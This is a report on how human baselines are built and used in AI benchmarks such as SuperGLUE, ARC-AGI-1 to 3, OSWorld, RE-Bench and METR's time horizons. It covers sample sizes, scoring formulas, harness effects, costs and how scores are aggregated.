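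The human samples are also too small for some of the comparisons. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. Its standard error is about 3 points, so the leading system's 92.4% is about one standard error higher. On COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, people got all 100 questions right. A group whose true accuracy was 97% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty, so a system with 99.4% on the full test might be more accurate than people.

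Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced some human scores. They cite ReCoRD, which paid $3.60 an hour, and MultiRC, where the error rate was 18.2% but the pay is unknown. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how much pay contributed.

Wrong answer keys are easier to demonstrate. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key marks "yes" as the correct response to whether washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader loses a point on this question, while a system trained on thousands of similar ones may gain it because it can learn the habits of the people who wrote the keys.

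Researchers calculated the human score differently for the two versions of SQuAD, a reading test. For the first, they collected at least three answers per question and marked one of them, as the human attempt, against the others. For the second, they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and chose the human answer by majority vote. The best systems beat the human score by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The second version also added questions with no answer, so the majority vote can't be the only reason for the smaller lead.

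Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman language understanding in the systems of the time, but that the same flaws prevent anyone from claiming the opposite. Their recommendations include publishing each person's answers so that readers can recalculate the human score with whatever statistic they need.

### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, each showing a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Drawing the right grid by luck is almost impossible, so zero is a sensible lower baseline and the share of puzzles solved is meaningful.

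For years, the main human reference for ARC was the scores of two people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that they scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, and that at least one of them solved each puzzle. In an early study, crowdworkers scored 83.8%, but on only 40 of the easier training puzzles.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, then tested 1,729 people from Mechanical Turk on all 800 public puzzles. Each person normally received five, with three attempts at each and no time limit per puzzle. The pay was $10, plus $1 for solving one randomly chosen puzzle and describing the solution adequately. About ten people tried each of the 400 puzzles in the harder evaluation set, with these results:

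| Evaluation set | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 95.8% | 97.8% | 98.8% |

The same data therefore support a human score of 48% or 99%. About a third of people solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, while 17% solved none.

Dropouts also make the average uncertain, because 242 of the 946 people in the evaluation group didn't finish. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the three-attempt average would be 55.9% if these people had failed all their remaining puzzles and 68.9% if they had solved them all. The researchers consider both extremes unrealistic.

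AI systems get two attempts per puzzle, so the comparable human average is 60.2%. When ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the test, announced the test's successor, it listed the human average as 64.2% in a table and stated that all scores allowed two attempts. But 64.2% is the average after three. The same table gives a "human panel" 98% on ARC-AGI-1. This matches both the better of the two early testers' scores on the private puzzles and the rounded share of public puzzles that at least one participant in LeGris's study solved in two attempts. According to a note under the table, the panel's score refers to the public puzzles, which suggests that it comes from LeGris's study.

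In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% with less computing power and 88% with more. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first time a system passed the "nominal human baseline". Both scores beat the crowdworkers' average, and the higher one also beats the early 83.8%, but neither reaches the two testers' 97% and 98%.

A human panel score, which counts every puzzle that at least one person solved, should also be compared with the combined score of a group of programs. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best program solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%. Comparing the best single program with a human panel makes the gap look larger than comparing two panels, or one program with one average person.

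### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

The successor test, ARC-AGI-2, has a published human score of 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle. They could be a different two each time, so the score doesn't mean that any one person solved every puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in supervised 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 plus $5 per solved puzzle. A candidate puzzle could enter the test only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. If a puzzle had several parts, called test pairs, solving one was enough. The 100% therefore comes from this selection rule and not from how well people did on a fixed set of puzzles.

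ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 technical report* says that about 9 or 10 people attempted each puzzle on average. With nine people, a puzzle that only one person in five can solve has a 56% chance of passing the rule, and one that only one in ten can solve has a 23% chance. The rule shows that a puzzle is solvable, but it also admits many puzzles that most people would fail.

There are several figures for how well individuals did. The last column compares each one with a system that solves 54% of the puzzles, the best result at the end of 2025.

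| Human score | What it counts | Normalized score of a system with 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved | 54% |
| 75% | Success rate when results are averaged by puzzle | 72% |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test pairs, after selection | 82% |
| 62% | Successful attempts, including rejected puzzles | 87% |
| 60% | Average person in ARC Prize's announcement | 90% |
| 48–53% | A blogger's estimate for the semi-private puzzles | 102–113% |

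The last estimate comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which first gave about 48% and later about 53%. It divides the average number of people who solved a semi-private puzzle, about 4.8, by the 9 or 10 who tried it. The estimate is rough, but it covers the same puzzles on which ARC Prize scores AI systems, whereas the 75% and 66% may include easier puzzles from other parts of the test.

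All the averages probably understate what people could do with more effort. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt. People also had a fixed 90 minutes and earned money for each solution, so they had a reason to abandon a hard puzzle and look for an easier one. But some puzzles may be hard for most people however long they try.

The date on which AI passed humans depends on which of these figures is the reference.

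| Test | Human reference | When AI passed it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowdworker, two attempts (60.2%) | Late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Better of two testers (98%) | Later than o3-preview, which scored 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average person, lower estimates (48–53%) | By the end of 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average person, ARC Prize's figure (60%) | 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people per puzzle (100%) | AI can match it but never pass it |

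Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, above every average in the earlier table. A forecast that uses the date when a model passes the human score has to specify which human score it means, as well as which test.

### Time, display and answer format

Similar people can score very differently under different conditions. In a controlled experiment, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images, taken from ten existing benchmarks and reduced to two options each. Some people saw the image for 80 milliseconds, while others looked as long as they liked, and the question came either before or after the image.

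People got 66.9% right when they glimpsed the image before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first group but only 6 beat the second. The condition matters even more after normalization. If 50% accuracy is set as zero, a model that scores 75% is at 148% of human level against the first group and 81% against the second.

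The number of answer options also changed the raw scores. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on 192 questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, mostly because the chance rate dropped to about 25%. Among people who saw the question in advance and had unlimited time, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, but chance-corrected accuracy fell only from about 47% to 44%. Correcting for chance can't account for the effect of viewing time, however.

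Display size may explain an even larger gap. V*, a test of small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. In Kang's experiment, people got at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even with only two options per question. Kang and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to see small targets on a fixed-size screen. They recommend letting people zoom, or stating that the display limited the human score.

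Published solving times are also inconsistent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the next test in the ARC series, states that a puzzle takes people about 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2. LeGris and colleagues measured an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set, while Chollet and colleagues report 2.7 minutes per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles therefore take ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by the first pair of figures, but less time by the second. The studies used different interfaces and may have differed in what they timed, such as whether they included the time people spent drawing the answer.

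### Reviews of human baselines

*Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) looks for such problems across the field by applying criteria from research on measurement and AI evaluation to existing studies. The 2025 workshop version covers 113 baselines and finds them neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Romero and colleagues summarize the main pitfalls it documents as samples that are small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. On almost every SuperGLUE task, people and models were scored on different questions.

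Wei and colleagues also published their criteria as a checklist for researchers who run human baseline studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. If the human score is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's score, developers have to justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, they have to explain why.

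Many benchmark papers would fail these requirements. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers introducing tests with questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human score, and another 28 reported one without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for its participants. As Kang and colleagues point out, missing documentation prevents others from repeating the studies or judging what a human-level score means, though it doesn't mean the studies were careless.

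### Calibrating to the world population

Romero and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, replacing each test's own group of people with the world's population. They start from questions with known human success rates, taken from five sources, including the school assessments PISA and TIMSS, and ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests.

A language model first rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5. In a separate prompt, a language model receives the question, a description of the people who took it and their success rate, and estimates what percentage of all people in the world would get it right. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA could calculate a man's walking speed from a formula. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling and health, and for what adults have forgotten since school.

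The estimated share of people who succeed, p, determines the difficulty level L:

L = −log_B(p), or equivalently p = B^(−L)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred can answer one at level 2. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each ability from how quickly the success rate falls as the rated demand rises. The base is about 5.1 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. One person in 133 could then answer a level-3 question for knowledge, but only one in about 33,000 could for volume. Without this correction, the same level would correspond to very different shares of people for different abilities.

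For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base is close to 1. Nearly as many people would succeed at level 5 as at level 1, so readers can learn little about human difficulty from the rated levels. For social reasoning, questions rated at higher levels even turned out to be easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few hard examples.

The method depends on whether a language model can predict how a different population would do. No one has given these questions to a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues tested a simpler case. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the people of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test.

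| Test | Average error of the models' estimates | Correlation with the true rates | Correlation if the subgroup's rate is left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | about 0.5–0.7 | about 0.83 |

On ICAR, the estimates were closer to the truth than the unchanged rates, which were off by 6.8 points on average. On TIMSS, which covers pupils in many countries, the models' adjustment made the correlation worse. This is a serious weakness because a world scale has to handle differences between countries. The check was also easier than the real task, since each subgroup was part of the group that the models had to predict. Going from 15-year-olds in school to all living people is a much larger step, and there is no known answer to check the estimates against.

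Romero and colleagues hope that better models and data will close this gap. They acknowledge that language models have a Western bias and that the errors on TIMSS grow with cultural distance, so the scale may treat the knowledge of some cultures as the standard for everyone.

AI can reach the world average more easily than the level of healthy, educated adults, because the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline. Romero and colleagues therefore use the world population to define the units of the scale. Researchers can then place any group of people, such as PISA's students, on that scale next to an AI system.

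## Human references for agents: actions, time and cost

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent completed a task in ten steps or a thousand, or in a minute or a day. Anyone comparing agents with people has to decide how many attempts, actions, hours or dollars each side gets, and how to handle the results of people who don't finish.

OSWorld, a set of 369 everyday computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, has one of the simpler human references. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who built it, gave the tasks to computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen them before. The students completed 72.36%, and a typical task took them about two minutes. Failed tasks lowered their score, as they do for agents. The figure describes capable newcomers, so people who use the same programs every day might do better.

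In December 2025 the AI company Simular reported 72.6% for its Agent S, which beat the students by less than one task out of 369. The agent made several attempts at each task and submitted the most promising one. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 and compared it with the same human score. The benchmark's maintainers had repaired many faulty tasks by then, but the human score still came from the original version. If some students had failed because of those faults, people would score higher on the repaired tasks. The human score also has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so GPT-5.4 was only about one standard error ahead.

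### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 includes effort in its score. It consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games, called environments, each with several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. An action is a move that affects the game, so thinking does not count as one, whether a person or a model does it.

If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took to complete it, then

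level score = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

A level that the AI doesn't complete scores 0. Random play almost never completes a level after the first, so 0 is a reasonable lower baseline. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI scores 100% if it completes the level in 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100.

But the last case can't occur in official tests, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%, and an agent that needs more than that limit gets 0.

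The levels in an environment have weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, because the early ones are easy and an agent may complete them by luck. With five levels, the last counts for a third of the score. The environment score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the total score is the unweighted mean of the environment scores.

Suppose an agent plays a five-level environment where the human baselines for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 40 actions. The agent completes these levels in 10, 40 and 60 actions but never completes the fourth. The same play can produce very different scores.

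| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of levels completed | 60% |
| Share of levels completed, weighted | 40% |
| Weighted efficiency, not squared | 26.7% |
| Weighted efficiency, squared (the official rule) | 18.9% |
| Official rule with human baselines 50% higher | 36.3% |

Efficiency can greatly affect an agent's score. In a 2025 trial on three hidden games, one program completed 12 levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%, while another completed one level with 79 actions and scored 3.70% (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025).

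The scoring formula in *ARC-AGI-3* allows a level score of up to 132%, rather than the 115% the paper describes, because it applies the cap before squaring. Good levels can make up for bad ones, up to the limit for the environment. An agent that reaches the cap on the first four of five levels can take almost 1.7 times the human number of actions on the last and still get 100% for the environment. A total of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that the AI at least matched the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize states that it does.

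### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the human baseline h was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level score could exceed 100%. On April 14, ARC Prize announced that it was changing h to the median player's action count on each level and raising the cap to 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two problems with the scoring. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make a low action count impossible however well the player did afterwards, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still finished below 100%.

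The change can more than double a score. If the baseline on a level moves from 10 actions to 15, an AI that takes 20 actions goes from 25% to 56% without playing any differently. The baseline is 1.5 times as high, and squaring makes the score 2.25 times as high. But ARC Prize reported that scores rose by only 0.5 percentage points. For AI, such a small rise is plausible because the best models scored under 1% at the time, and multiplying a score that low by 2.25 adds little.

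| Level score with the old baseline | With a baseline 50% higher | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 4% | 9% | 5 |
| 25% | 56% | 31 |
| 44% | 100% | 56 |
| 100% | 132% (capped) | 32 |

The gain is proportional to the old score until the cap takes effect, so the choice of baseline mattered little in April 2026, when AI systems completed hardly any levels. It matters most for systems that complete many levels inefficiently, and much less for those that use far fewer actions than people do.

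ARC Prize reports the same 0.5-point increase for humans, which is harder to explain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% under the new rules. At that level, even a 10% rise in the baselines should add several points to the human score.

The published AI scores don't show how large the effect was. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro led at launch with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. The version of *ARC-AGI-3* dated April 20 puts Opus first with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. Raising the human baseline or the cap can't lower the score for the same play, so something else must have lowered GPT-5.4's score.

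### A median of the people who finished

The new rule takes the median only among players who completed the level. ARC Prize ranks them by number of actions and uses the middle player's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if an even number finished. How far this is from the second-best player's count depends on how many people finished.

| Players who completed the level | Old baseline | New baseline |
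|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2nd | 2nd |
| 3 | 2nd | 2nd |
| 4 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 5 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 10 | 2nd | 6th |

If the old rule also ranked players level by level, the change made no difference on levels that only two or three people completed. These tend to be the last levels, which have the largest weights. In 5 of the 25 public environments, at most three people completed the last level.

At least two people had to solve each environment from start to finish, which is why ARC Prize calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans. But of the 342 human plays in the public set's replays, only 145 (42%) were full solves. All ten players finished r11l, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The private environments, on which ARC Prize scores AI systems, are harder, so the share of full solves there is probably lower.

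Bp35 has nine levels, and the last one counts for a fifth of the score. The human baseline on that level comes from the slower of the only two people who completed it. The four others who reached the level but didn't complete it don't affect the baseline.

Leaving out people who fail avoids a practical problem. If they counted as slower than everyone who finished, the median player on bp35's last level would not have completed it, so there would be no action count to divide by. In 15 of the 25 public environments, fewer than half the plays ended in a full solve. A rule based on typical players would therefore need a different scale, such as each person's own score with zeros for unfinished levels. OpenAI's estimate of 48% uses such a scale.

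After the launch, critics objected that comparing "100%" for humans with "under 1%" for AI was misleading. The human figure is the share of environments that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is based on squared efficiency relative to a strong human player. The Decoder also warned that the benchmark didn't measure people and machines on the same scale. Others complained that squaring lowers scores too much for any play below human level, and that the cap keeps scores from reflecting play above it.

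The benchmark's designers defend squaring as a way to penalize brute force. Without it, an agent that took twice as many actions as the human would still get half the credit. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argues that ordinary people solve the environments without instructions or special tools, so a generally intelligent machine should too.

The critics are right about the scale. Comparing an AI score of 1% with the average tester's 48% is fairer, and the gap was still very large in March 2026. Changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median only partly answered the objection that it was too strict, because the median still excludes everyone who gave up. The designers' argument for counting actions is stronger. A program that stumbles on the solution after thousands of moves hasn't learned the game the way a person does in a few minutes, yet both would get the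 same score under a plain completion rate.

The selection of people and environments also tends to raise the human standard. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate environments and revised or dropped those that fewer than two people solved. It also excluded sessions in which people clicked quickly through the games with little effort. As on ARC-AGI-2, people earned a $5 bonus for each environment they solved, which gave them a reason to skip the hard ones.

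### Memory and the test setup

The human baseline is the same for every model, but the software around the model, called the harness, varies. ARC Prize reports scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory management, which carries the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes long conversations.

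OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public environments with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When its reasoning was kept and old material was summarized, the same model scored 38.3%. Measured against the average tester's estimated 48%, these scores are 28% and 80% of human level.

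The gap was just as wide for the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter to reach 100% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). On the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and Fable scored 79% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Fable's 97.72% must therefore come from the adapter.

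| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 97.7% |

Fable leads with one harness and GPT-6.2 with the other. Mixing the columns can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the private environments. Astra's result used the adapter, while Sol's used the standard setup, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

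The adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human test, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking one move earlier. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions. A third setup, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs. ARC Prize treats those results separately because the human testers had no such tools. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings could be unfair, but that he accepts it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

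ARC Prize's annual competition sets a hardware budget instead. Entrants run their programs without internet access and can build them specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. These scores are weak evidence of how the agents would rank against GPT-6.2, which had far more computing power but no special preparation for the games.

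With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because of the cap, its score of 98.6% doesn't reflect this lead. The old baseline would probably have changed the score little, because even if the second-best player needed a third fewer actions than the median, an agent at Astra's average would still reach the cap.

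### What a human attempt costs

Action counts don't include the cost of a model's reasoning, so ARC Prize also reports cost. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $342 each. The human testers received $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. On these figures, the AI cost about 27 times as much per game.

This comparison is between an AI that solves nearly every game and people who often fail. If people solve 42% of the games they attempt, as they did on the public set, each solved game costs about $30 in attempts plus the $5 bonus, so the AI is only about 10 times as expensive. The true ratio may be even lower, because the private games are harder for people.

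ARC Prize also prices the energy a human brain would use at household electricity rates, which comes to 0.067 cents per game. Against that reference, the AI is about 500,000 times as expensive. But the AI's price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as energy, while the brain's figure leaves out everything an employer has to pay for. Someone deciding whether to hire a person or run a model needs the cost of a solved task. The energy figure is useful for comparing brains with computer chips, but only if the chips are also measured by their electricity.

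### RE-Bench and the time budget

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with human experts at AI research. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) built seven open-ended tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster or a small model predict text better. Each comes with a working but weak starting solution and a strong reference solution that the participants don't see. The score is

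(result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting solution, and 1 means the result equals the reference solution. Because the upper baseline is this solution rather than a typical person's performance, the experts are also scored on the same scale. In 71 eight-hour attempts, 61 experts improved on the starting solution 82% of the time and matched or beat the reference solution 24% of the time.

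These failures stay in the results, unlike those in ARC-AGI-3. An expert who achieves nothing gets 0, which lowers the human average. This is possible because the upper baseline doesn't depend on how any of the experts did.

Whether AI or people did better depended on how much time they had.

| Total time per task | Best AI agents compared with the experts |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | About 4 times the experts' score |
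| 8 hours | Slightly below the experts |
| 32 hours | About half the experts' score |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they got results early, but the experts gained more from additional time. All three comparisons used the same tasks and the same scale, so both "four times as good as experts" and "half as good" depend on the time allowed as well as on the agents.

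The total time could also be divided in different ways. Someone with eight hours can make one long attempt, while an agent can make 16 half-hour attempts and keep the best. The human result for 32 hours was the best of several eight-hour attempts by different experts. A single team working on one solution for all 32 hours might have done better or worse.

A time budget also treats an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of an expert's, although the expert's hour costs far more. An eight-hour run cost about $123 in model fees, while METR paid experts about $1,855 per attempt. For the price of one expert attempt, a user could have bought about 15 such runs, or 120 hours of agent time. RE-Bench's agents are from 2024, so the point at which people overtook them is weak evidence about current systems. Even so, the comparison shows that a claim about human-level performance is incomplete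 without a budget.

### How METR times people

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) applied it to 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering and AI research. For each agent, researchers fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

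If everyone in the human reference group had taken twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double. The horizons' rate of growth would stay the same, because they would all be multiplied by the same number.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses task times from hired professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The time for a task is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time someone took when checking the task for faults.

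Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. If the failures count as 8 hours each, the mean rises to 4.3, and even that is too low if those two would have needed longer. METR leaves out failed attempts because its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, such as losing interest in a long one.

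In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included, which raised them by between 28% and 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short compared with short ones and could also affect the growth rate.

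The same exclusion makes AI look weaker in both METR's measure and ARC-AGI-3. In ARC-AGI-3, it means AI is compared with a faster group of people. In METR's tasks, it shortens the human time assigned to the same work, so an agent that completes the work is credited with a shorter task.

### Contractors and maintainers

But METR's times can also overstate how long a task would take an employee who knows the project, because a contractor seeing it for the first time has to learn how it works. On a small number of real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code.

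METR therefore describes a two-hour task as two hours of work for someone with little or no context, such as a new hire. In January 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. Dividing that by 5 and by 18 gives 64 and about 18 minutes of a maintainer's time. The conversion is rough because the ratio comes from a few problems in one organization and may be much smaller for self-contained tasks, which require less prior knowledge.

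Both references are valid. The contractor's time better matches an agent that also starts without context. An employer estimating how much of an experienced employee's work an agent could take over needs the maintainer's time, because using the contractor's would overestimate the agent.

Differences between individuals add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 if it affected all tasks in the same direction. For Opus 4.5, this gives a range of 2.3 to 12 hours.

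### Estimated times and the 2026 revisions

METR has more trouble timing people as tasks get longer, because each attempt takes days and costs more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and revised the human times of 26 existing ones. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those, so the other 26 have estimated times. The horizons of the strongest models depend most on long tasks, and therefore rest mainly on estimates of how long a person would take.

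The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one GPT-4 version's horizon from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes most of these changes to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs. It corrected a statistical error in March, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

A further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It added tasks with much longer estimated human times and tasks that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Completion time can't serve as the human reference for such work unless people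 first agree on what counts as finished.

Even accurate human times measure difficulty for AI unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

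### Comparing success rates instead

A 50% success rate means something different on a task that every professional finishes than on one that most abandon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using human success rates as the reference. An agent's horizon is then the task length at which its success rate falls to that of METR's contractors, with their failed attempts included.

The results are extremely sensitive to the human data. One version of the post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a horizon of more than 800,000 years. In a comment, the post's author reports that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 35.9 minutes under the assumption that well-paid, motivated people would do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks.

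This happens because both success rates decline as tasks get longer. If they decline at a similar pace, the two curves are almost parallel, and a small change in the height of one can move their crossing point far or remove it. METR gives little weight to its contractors' success rates because the contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The proposal argues that imperfect human data is better than a fixed 50% target, but agrees that METR needs better baselines. To collect them, METR would have to pay people enough to persist with tasks that take days, and record how long those who failed had tried.

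## Combining tasks into one number and ranking systems

After choosing a lower and an upper baseline for every task, evaluators still have to combine the normalized scores into one number. If system A scores higher than system B on every task, no common method puts B ahead. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) proves this for weighted sums without negative weights, and it also holds for medians and capped scores, provided that every task's upper baseline is above its lower one. Rankings of two systems can therefore disagree only if each wins some tasks, which is common among strong systems on a large benchmark.

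### Five aggregates and their baselines

The capped mean is the average when scores above 100% count as 100% and, usually, negative scores count as 0%. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of 100%. If negative scores count as 0%, the optimality gap equals 100% minus the capped mean, so both rank systems in the same order.

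Suppose a system scores 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 120%, 300% and 2,000% on eight tasks. The first row of the table gives its aggregate scores. Each other row gives the aggregates after a weaker human reference halves one task's span, which doubles the system's score on that task.

| Task with half the span | Mean | Median | IQM | Capped mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 328% | 70% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
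| The 2,000% task | 578% | 70% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| The 40% task | 333% | 80% | 85% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| The 20% task | 330% | 70% | 75% | 65% | 35% |

The mean is most sensitive to the human baseline on the tasks where the system is strongest. Capping removes this sensitivity on tasks where the system scores above 100%, but the capped mean still changes with the baseline on any task where the system scores between 0% and 100%. The median and the IQM change only if a new baseline affects the middle of the sorted scores.

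### MuZero and Agent57

In 2020, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared Agent57 with MuZero on 57 Atari games, counting the human tester's score on each game as 100%. They published the mean, the median, the capped mean and the number of games in which each agent outscored the tester. The other two rows of the table can be calculated from their list of average scores for each game.

| Measure over 57 games | MuZero | Agent57 | Leader |
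|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% | MuZero |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% | MuZero |
| IQM of the game averages | about 2,970% | about 2,140% | MuZero |
| Games won against the other agent | 33 | 23 | MuZero |
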